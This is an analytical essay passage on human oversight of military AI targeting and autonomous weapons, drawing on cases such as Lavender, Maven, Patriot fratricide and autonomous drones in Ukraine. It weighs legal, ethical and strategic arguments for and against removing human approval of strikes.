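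There is much less public evidence about officers' power to refuse a target. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, which would make an officer reluctant to slow the process. The Cove's article ends by reminding Australian officers that they can say no. Even without any threat, officers have more incentive to approve a target than to reject it. An officer who rejects a real launcher may have to explain why it later fired on friendly troops, while one who approves a false target can point out that the software recommended it.

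An armed force could measure much of this by mixing known false targets into the recommendations its officers review during exercises and counting how many they reject. A low count would show that the approval step was failing, and giving some officers more time or better information would help show why.

### A five-second minimum, or no AI at all

ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress. Defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. ARI wants human approval to be the default and full automation to be an exception that someone has to justify.

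The five-second figure rests on research into how fast people grasp a situation. ARI reports that people cannot form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and that they keep gaining until about seven. One of the two studies it cites concerns drivers of automated cars, who need to see where the nearby traffic is. Judging whether a truck is a launcher, and whether anyone lives next door, is harder. The five-second figure also conflicts with ARI's own argument that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as in the Tornado case, an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in time. ARI maintains that the difference between manual and automatic control is then meaningless.

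The rule would also do little about target lists. The 20 seconds reportedly spent on each Lavender target is already four times the five-second minimum, and an extra five seconds would not have revealed the school in Minab. ARI concedes that time alone is not enough, and that operators also need training, a clear display of the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question recommendations. It also proposes that companies document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would help with competence.

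The Cove's proposals address the quality of the review more directly. Before a strike, an operator would read out the software's confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve the riskiest strikes. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence available "independent of the AI". A reviewer who had only the old Minab records could not have answered that question well. Each check would add time to a process that the software is mainly sold to shorten.

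More than 200 civil society groups and advocates rejected this approach in June 2026. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reports that they called for an immediate halt to AI in military kill chains. They argued that a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and may only rubber-stamp them. As evidence they cited nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours of the Iran campaign, twice the pace in the US government's sworn declaration. Lavender and Minab support their doubts about human approval as armed forces have practised it. These cases don't prove that every form of review must fail, and the mistranslated "payment" is a small counterexample. The groups' argument about incentives is stronger, because a military that buys software for its speed has a reason to keep reviews short.

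### People also make mistakes

Defenders of targeting software reply that people make mistakes too. In a Lawfare article, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) describes two such mistakes in Afghanistan. A 2015 US strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 US strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. Without AI, the record in Minab would still have been outdated.

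Software can also give reviewers some of the independent information they lack. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing military databases with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person, The Decoder reports. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since changed Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the underlying databases. Reviewers may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

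Human intervention can make things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. Kahn concludes that just placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. A catapult launch is a favourable case for automation, though, because engineers can test it repeatedly against a known right answer, whereas a building in a target database can become a school after its entry was last updated.

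A reviewer's usefulness depends on which mistakes they can catch. At Maven's older accuracy, the software would identify 60 of 100 objects correctly, and so would a reviewer who accepted all its answers. To match the 84 that analysts working alone would get right, the reviewer would have to correct 24 of the 40 mistakes without rejecting any correct answers. If newer software is more accurate than the analysts, a reviewer who overrules it on a hunch may do more harm than good, but one who has seen a recent photograph of the school's new entrance can still prevent a disaster.

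## Weapons that have selected and struck targets on their own

For decades, armed forces have used some weapons that strike without anyone approving the particular target, so there is no reviewer to catch a mistake. Designers limited the older ones to a very narrow range of targets, so that a footstep, a radar signal or a missile diving at a ship was enough to identify one. A few drones now use software that searches camera images for soldiers, vehicles or fuel tanks.

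### Mines, ship guns and missile batteries

An anti-personnel mine is the simplest case. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls it autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it" in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). The soldiers who lay a mine choose where it goes and what weight sets it off, but not when it explodes, which may be long after the war. A single pressure sensor replaces the find, fix, track and target steps of the kill chain, and it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Once the mine is laid, the only way to prevent the explosion is to go back and clear it.

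Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, can carry out the whole kill chain. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target and assess the kill by itself. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator can switch on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. He said about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

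The ship's crew decides where and when the Phalanx gun operates, within limits its designers set on what it may shoot at. Anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft are hard to mistake for anything else at sea, but the current version can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, which are easier to confuse with something harmless. The crew can switch the gun off but has little time to do so, since a missile flying at the speed of sound covers the last three kilometres in about nine seconds. This short warning is partly why US policy treats defensive systems more leniently.

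Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles, is fully automated only when switched to automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in a much more crowded sky, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to use semi-automatic mode, and by the end of the war the Army trusted automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, urged caution in 1992, without success.

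During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The first was a British Tornado, which the software misclassified as a missile that homes in on radars. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot crew fired in self-defence on the system's recommendation. People therefore took part in that engagement, even if they had little reason to doubt the system.

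A battery destroyed the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, after an officer ordered launchers to "ready". This case is closer to full automation. Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its seeker and found the jet. Nobody had selected the F/A-18, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had fired on. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. A human could therefore have stopped the strike, but only by realising in time that the target was false.

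A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. US batteries mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once per 20,500 sorties, yet those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can account for a large share of engagements.

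An Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots and still held it when Hawley wrote in 2017. Hawley argues that crew training matters as well as the operating mode, because an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

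### Munitions that search for a target

A pilot who fires a radar-homing missile believes there is an enemy radar in a particular place. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker and homes in on the radar's signal. Nobody controls it after launch, and Horowitz points out that the radar could be on top of a school.

Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, can find and attack a radar that its operators did not specify. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" and lists the steps it performs, from searching for enemy radars to destroying them. IAI's website says operators can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Harpy patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that turns on nearby, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*.

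People choose the area Harpy searches, the time of launch and the kind of signal it looks for. IAI sells it as a fire-and-forget weapon, so nobody has to supervise it after launch. Many armed forces tolerate this because the target type is narrow. An air-defence radar gives off a recognisable signal, so Harpy won't mistake a tractor for one. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the radar, so Harpy could still strike a radar beside a school.

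A UN panel of experts on Libya described Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to their operators. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report does not make clear whether the drones killed anyone. After the press noticed the passage in 2021, many people still took it as the first case of a machine killing on its own.

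### Following a target that a person has picked

Most "AI drones" in Ukraine are limited to terminal guidance. A typical example is the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the operator picks a target in the video and locks on to it. A program on board then follows the contrasting shape in the image and corrects the flight path, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The program doesn't classify what it is following, so it would follow a tractor the same way it would follow a tank.

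With terminal guidance, people find the target and decide to attack it, and the machine takes over tracking and the last part of the engagement. This partial automation is common. According to CSIS, all mass-produced Molniya drones now have terminal guidance, and Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. Ukraine adopted the technique on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs.

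Some drones continue an attack after losing the link to their pilot, and nobody can then stop them. If the pilot has locked on to a truck and a child climbs out after the signal is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack. A Phalanx crew can switch off its gun even when nobody approved the targets. Whether a person chose the target is therefore a separate question from whether a person can stop the attack.

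Terminal guidance can also become target selection. Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that may carry a library of permitted targets and can continue after jamming. If such a drone lost sight of the truck its pilot had chosen and attacked a different truck that matched its library, the software would have selected the target.

It is hard to tell from video which of these things has happened. ZALA Aero, the Russian company that makes the Lancet attack drone, says the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. AI might have steered the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like a human operator's.

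### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Ars Technica called it a one-time test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

*Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* (Smith) describes ten quadcopters that flew towards the front line and switched into an AI mode called "Terminator". They cut their communications link, searched for targets and attacked. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware). *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the toll at two or more combatants.

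If this account is right, the engagement was fully automated. People chose the area and the moment of launch. The drones then performed every step from find to engage, and nobody could stop them once they had cut the link. People did the assessment afterwards.

The target type was much broader than Harpy's. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who disclosed the test, as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". On that description, the software had to distinguish people and vehicles from their surroundings, but not soldiers from civilians, or a fighting soldier from one who was surrendering. The morality of the attack therefore depended almost entirely on the choice of area. That choice resembled an order to shell a field, and how defensible it was depends on how sure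 the commanders were that only Russian troops were there.

The evidence is thin because it comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, and Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. A drone maker gains from a reputation for advanced technology, but the story was awkward for Ukraine, which officially does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. The test also doesn't seem to have persuaded Kokhanovskyy to automate every step. Small Wars Journal reports that his next project, a battery of 64 drones that intercept other drones, still requires a human at the last step.

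### Russian drones without antennas

Investigators have physical evidence for the Russian cases. The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

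By the summer of 2026, Ukrainians were finding the same arrangement in Russian Molniya drones. Euromaidan Press reports in *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) that the ordinary Molniya needs an operator and a radio link, but the new version carries only a camera and a computer. Levytska (2026) reports in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* that on 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using the new version "en masse" in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia.

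Three days later, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, based on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out how they believe the attack worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and it navigated by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images. Near the station, it was meant to pick its own final target, such as a propane tank, which its software had been trained to recognise. The drone exploded before reaching that stage. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and blew up beside it.

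There is good evidence that no operator was controlling the drones. They had no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. An operator can control a drone without radio through a fibre-optic cable, and Beskrestnov has said that Russia is testing a Molniya of that kind. But investigators found a camera and a computer in the wreckage, and have not reported a cable.

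A drone without an operator hasn't necessarily selected a target, though. It could fly to fixed coordinates and explode there, using the computer only to navigate. The Nvidia chip shows only that the drone could have run recognition software. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, which is a weaker claim than that the drone selected targets. The code is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian experts who examined the unencrypted computer said it showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to attack.

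The Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people, so outsiders depend on Ukrainian officials' account of what was inside it. That drone hit a building, so the crash can't confirm that its software had picked out a tank. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Russia sent drones to attack the city without an operator, and makes it likely that they were meant to choose their final targets. It doesn't establish what, if anything, the fatal drone had selected in its last seconds.

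It is also debatable whether this engagement was fully automated. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", though they also seem to have selected a particular petrol station. US policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and the tanks at one station could be called a target group. But nobody approved the particular tank, so the engagement could also be called fully automated.

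The drone killed the three people because it flew badly. Neither the operators nor the software seems to have selected them as targets. Whoever is legally responsible, full automation removed the last person who could have tried to prevent the deaths. A human pilot watching the video might have steered round the building or crashed the drone somewhere empty, though pilots also hit things by mistake.

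Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts told the Times these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. They may be only the first that investigators have documented in detail. CSIS had already written about civilian casualties from the V2U, and Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

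### Why such strikes are still rare

Russia is probably using far fewer of the new drones than "en masse" suggests. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launched up to 10 Molniyas of all kinds a day towards Zaporizhzhia, or about 300 a month, and only some of these were the new version. The main units flying it are those Russia uses to test new drone technology. Beskrestnov has also said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, and it covers Molniyas of every kind.

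Terminal guidance already solves much of the problem that leads armed forces to want autonomy. Jamming usually cuts a drone's link to its pilot near the target, and a drone that can fly the last kilometre alone can still hit what the pilot chose. It needs to choose the target itself only when the link fails earlier or there are too few pilots. Adding that ability could also double the price of the simplest model, since the Nvidia computers cost a few hundred dollars each and the first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300.

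The drone also has to recognise its target among sheds, civilian cars and the defender's decoys. Horowitz argues that commanders have strong reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, because their own lives may depend on those weapons. This argument is stronger for weapons that might hit friendly troops than for those that might hit a foreign city, since the Russian army loses only an inexpensive drone if a Molniya mistakes one building in Zaporizhzhia for another.

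Without a link to its operator, a drone also can't send back video, so the army that launched it can't see what it hit, or why it missed, unless it sends another drone to look, as the Ukrainians did near Bakhmut. Nobody can be sure how rare these strikes are, because an autonomous drone that explodes leaves no operator's log or recorded video, and the new Molniya has a circuit that blows it up if someone opens the cover.

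Weapons that select and strike targets on their own will probably become more common. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Beskrestnov expects Russia to add target recognition to its long-range Shahed drones. He also expects jamming to make satellite navigation impossible across Russia, which would give Ukraine a reason to add target recognition to its own long-range drones.

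### The decisions that people kept

None of these cases comes close to automating the whole process. People decided to fight the war, chose the field near Chasiv Yar and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and launched the drones. Even Phalanx, which can carry out all six steps, does so only around a ship that a navy has deployed and after the crew has turned it on. CSIS describes Russia's progress as "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that individual drones can act alone while people run the wider operation.

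In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked together. If the software changed the route, it chose where to attack as well as what to hit, and a commander would normally choose where to attack. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected these seven. Even if no operator did, Russian forces had already ordered an attack, and the drones changed its location.

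## The arguments for and against removing the last human decision

In a partly automated kill chain, the last human decision is whether to approve a particular target. An armed force can remove that decision and still make every earlier one itself, as Russia probably meant to do at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Supporters of removing it cite speed, jamming, rivalry and accuracy, but none of these is a reason to let machines decide whether to fight a war.

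### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the best-known example of the argument from speed in a podcast interview. He defended the use of AI in Golden Dome, a planned missile defence that would put US weapons in space, by imagining having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

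1. A hypersonic missile may leave the defender only 90 seconds.
2. No person can identify the missile and approve a shot in that time. Objection: 90 seconds is long enough to press a stop button, and perhaps to approve the shot.
3. Waiting for approval would therefore let the missile through.
4. Firing automatically at a missile in space puts hardly anyone at risk.
5. So the defence should fire without waiting for approval.

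At five times the speed of sound, the missile would cover about 150 kilometres in those 90 seconds. That is little time to find and hit it, but a watch officer could use some of it to stop a shot at the wrong object. Michael had a better reason to doubt the officer's value: a person "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the system is aiming at. An officer who sees only a dot on a screen adds little, even with more time.

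Michael called the risk low because the shot would take place in space, against something already coming at the defender. Those reasons hold for a missile, because its flight path shows that it is a threat, nobody is on board, and there are no houses nearby. Much the same is true of his other example, a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. But a man with a rifle in a village may be a guard or a farmer, or may be about to surrender, and other people are probably nearby. The attacker can also often wait. A government can therefore automate its missile defence and still require human approval for every attack on a person. Even defences against objects need limits, because Patriot batteries defending against missiles shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

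Supporters who extend the argument to attacks on people have to show that those attacks also move too fast for human approval. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, try to do this in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, named after a television comedy in which two women fall behind a conveyor belt and start hiding the chocolates. They expect sensors and drones to require decisions faster than officers can make them, and officers to respond by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without scrutiny or changing the software's settings without permission. Human approval would then slow the armed force down without giving it real control.

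This describes a badly run headquarters well, but it assumes that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. An officer facing an incoming missile can't, but a commander working through a list of buildings can order fewer strikes an hour. Hill and Gerras cite Lavender as an example, but no incoming missile forced the Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each name to decide that quickly.

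### When the link fails

1. Enemy jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator.
2. Without the link, a weapon that needs approval can't complete its attack. Objection: it can if the operator chose the target before the link failed.
3. So armed forces need weapons that can choose targets themselves.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of autonomy as a fail-safe. Terminal guidance already covers most short attacks, so the argument for letting the weapon select targets applies only when the link fails before anyone has seen a target, as can happen far behind the front.

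When jamming cuts a weapon off from its operator, the alternative to an autonomous attack may be no attack at all, so the argument has some force. But jamming that stops an operator from approving a target also stops them from calling off a mistaken attack. An enemy that can jam a weapon may also be able to deceive it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists hacking and false signals among the dangers. The argument is therefore strongest for narrow target types, such as air-defence radars, and much weaker in a town.

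### Rivals who will not hold back

1. Rivals such as China will build weapons that strike without approval.
2. These will defeat weapons that have to wait for a person. Objection: a state can answer a drone swarm with automatic defences against drones, without automating attacks on people.
3. No agreement will restrain the rivals.
4. So a state that holds back will lose.

The ICRC counters the claim about agreements with the example of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States banned them in 1995, before anyone had fielded them, and the ban has worked. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replies that states gave up very little, because lasers that blind people temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries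 do.

A requirement for human approval would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could set its drones to require approval during an inspection and change the software settings when a war began.

These are good reasons to doubt that a promise of restraint would hold, but they don't show that matching a rival is wise. A state has no reason to buy a weapon that often hits the wrong truck just because a rival has one. The argument for matching would also justify copying a rival's chemical weapons.

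### Fewer mistakes than people make

1. Tired, frightened or angry soldiers make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes.
2. Machines don't tire, panic or take revenge.
3. Machines could therefore come to hit fewer civilians than soldiers do. Objection: a lower error rate can still mean more dead civilians if it leads to more strikes.
4. If they do, armed forces should let them choose targets.

Distance from the battlefield does not protect people from these weaknesses. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes drone pilots whose fatigue, distress and mental overload slow their reactions and cause mistakes. Heller (2023) disputes the claim that machines, lacking human understanding and compassion, can never comply with the law of war. A weapon doesn't have to feel pity to hold fire when it detects a child. Critics have called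 Heller too optimistic about the technology, and Heller (2025) answers them at length in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person with an AI adviser. They cite research in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If people see targets the same way, that is a reason to distrust the combination of person and software, but an armed force could fix the problem by removing the software rather than the person.

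The argument depends on how accurately people and machines identify the same targets with the same information. Human analysts were more accurate than Maven in its older figures. The number of strikes also matters. Soldiers who misidentify 10 per cent of targets in 100 strikes hit 10 wrong targets, while a machine that misidentifies 5 per cent in 300 strikes hits 15.

### Targets unlike the training images

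The commonest argument against removing approval is that the software isn't good enough.

1. Recognition software learns from examples and can fail on things that don't resemble them.
2. War produces many such things, partly because the enemy tries to create them. Objection: commanders can keep the weapon to targets and places where it has done well in tests.
3. Without human approval, nobody catches the failure before the strike.
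4. So armed forces should not remove approval yet.

Wood and colleagues question whether the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained on enough data for a weapon likely to kill a vehicle's crew. Its algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. Running time is a crude measure, because an algorithm can learn far more from 800,000 varied photographs than from ten hours of film of one road. It would be more useful to know whether the images include tanks under snow or camouflage nets, and civilian vehicles that look like tanks.

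Enemies will look for weaknesses in autonomous weapons, and the ICRC argues that deception and countermeasures make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. Anthropic also cited unreliability in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Restricting a weapon to familiar conditions works well for one that attacks radars at sea, but less well for one that attacks trucks. A commander who excludes every condition that might cause the second weapon to misidentify a target may have few places left to use it. Human approval is only a partial remedy, because automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve the weapon's mistake.

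### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects, to avoid excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. The ICRC draws on all three duties in its argument about what a commander can know when switching on an autonomous weapon.

1. Every strike must satisfy all three duties.
2. Whether it does depends on the circumstances at the time of the strike.
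3. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. Objection: that person may know enough if the target type, the area and the time are narrow.
4. So activating the weapon is lawful only if every strike it might make would be lawful.

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, civilian objects, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC warns that, to a sensor, a soldier lowering a rifle to surrender could look similar to one preparing to raise a rifle and fire. Surrender also has no single agreed sign. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others only as a request to talk. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature, but a utility truck becomes a target only while the enemy uses it, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.

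Schmitt suggests that designers could build a weapon that estimates how likely a person is to be a lawful target. Detecting a child would lower the estimate, detecting someone firing a missile would raise it, and the weapon would hold fire if too much doubt remained. Sensors may come to recognise a child reliably, but it is much harder to recognise intent, such as whether a wounded man crawling towards a rifle is trying to reach it or get past it.

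Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a blast will kill, but the value of destroying a tank depends on the state of the battle. Schmitt proposes that people set a cautious limit in advance on the civilian harm allowed for each tank. The weapon could raise the limit if it found tanks massed together, or adjust it according to whether the tank was heading for the front.

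Suppose a commander sets such a limit for tanks near a bridge, and an hour later the enemy unit there agrees to surrender. Destroying a tank no longer brings the same advantage, but the weapon still applies the old limit. Schmitt accepts that operators must be able to adjust the limits as the battle changes. Adjusting them during a flight requires a link to the weapon, so this defence fails where jamming blocks the link, which is where its supporters say autonomy is most needed.

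The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If a bus stops beside a missile launcher, an operator watching the video can call off the strike. According to the ICRC, an attacker may have to use a weapon that allows this, where feasible, instead of one that doesn't. The attacker also can't excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon acts too fast for people to intervene. The same autonomous weapon could therefore be lawful for an armed force with no alternative and unlawful for one with a better-controlled drone available.

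### Who answers for the wrong bus

The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law, gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but hits a bus full of civilians. Many lawyers fear a "responsibility gap" in such cases.

1. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of a person's intent.
2. If a weapon selects its own target, nobody intended the strike on that target. Objection: someone intended to release the weapon in that place, and that act can itself be a crime.
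3. A court can't punish a machine.
4. So some unlawful killings would leave nobody to punish.

Schmitt thinks existing law can already hold the relevant people responsible. A programmer who designs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a commander who orders it. A superior who knew of the operation and failed to stop it, or who later failed to hold those responsible to account, is also responsible. On this view, prosecutors don't have to show that anyone foresaw the specific harm the weapon caused.

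Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law ties intent to a specific attack, but the operator of a jammed drone never sees the target it selects. After the strike, investigators may be unable to verify what the drone detected. A commander is therefore unlikely to face prosecution if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching.

The law of the International Criminal Court supports part of this reply. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires both intent and knowledge. In the Katanga case, the court declined to accept a lower standard, under which foreseeing a risk and accepting it would be enough. According to the Asser Institute's summary of work by the lawyer Marta Bo, even that standard would often be too hard to meet, because autonomy changes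 what the people using a weapon can know.

The disagreement is clearer in cases that differ in what the commander knows. A commander who knows that buses use the road all day, and that the software can't tell them from tanks, is close to Schmitt's example and has a weak defence. If careful tests did not reveal the failure, probably nobody is guilty, but the same is true when an ordinary missile loses its guidance. The hardest case is a commander who knows there is a one-in-fifty chance of hitting a bus and launches anyway. That may well be reckless, and autonomous weapons could make such launches routine, but recklessness may not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court.

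Giving a supervisor a stop button wouldn't necessarily close the gap in criminal responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for expected war crimes depends largely on whether a legal system treats a failure to act like an act. Legislators could change that, and could make the reckless use of autonomous weapons a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable.

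### Death by algorithm

1. To kill people without violating their dignity, a being capable of moral judgement has to make the decision. Objection: gunners and bomber crews already kill people they have never seen or considered.
2. A machine isn't capable of moral judgement.
3. So a machine that selects a person to kill violates that person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target.

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called removing the last human decision "death by algorithm". Heyns (2017) argues that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to the human autonomy that people often see as the basis of moral agency.

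Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that a gunner shells a position, while the software singles out a person for matching a profile. There is something disturbing about that, but it is not obvious that the gunner shows more respect for the person being shelled. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. The argument does not apply to Michael's interceptor, because its target is a missile, not a person.

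### Soldiers who can say no

1. Soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and some of them do.
2. A weapon carries out whatever attack its controllers program. Objection: designers could program it to refuse some orders, such as an attack on a hospital.
3. A government with such weapons therefore needs fewer people to agree to a massacre.
4. So replacing soldiers with them removes a check on governments.

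A government that wants to fire on a crowd of protesters needs hundreds of soldiers willing to shoot, and some may refuse or warn the crowd. If it had autonomous drones, it would need only a few technicians. The ICRC (2026) warns that armed forces and police could use anti-personnel autonomous weapons in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

A built-in rule for refusing certain orders would help against a rogue operator or a mistaken order, but it would do little against a government that controls the software and can delete the rule. Soldiers are also an unreliable check, since many have obeyed unlawful orders, but a government can't remove their ability to refuse with a software update.

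*Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) takes no side on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, because its argument applies either way. The argument from refusal also applies either way, since a more accurate weapon would carry out a massacre more accurately. But requiring human approval for each target wouldn't fully restore the check that refusal provides. One willing officer could approve thousands of names from a list, while an army without such software would need many more people to find and attack those targets.

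### A war that nobody chose

1. Two hostile armed forces deploy weapons that respond to each other within seconds.
2. One weapon mistakes something harmless for an attack and fires.
3. The other side's weapons fire back before anyone can find out what happened. Objection: an armed force can automate its defence and still require a person to order any return strike.
4. So the two countries could slide into a war that neither government chose.

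The false missile track that led a Patriot battery to destroy an American jet shows how such a mistake could begin. Hill and Gerras cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", in which small errors spread through complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. They apply it to officers who improvise under pressure, so people can cause these accidents as well as prevent them.

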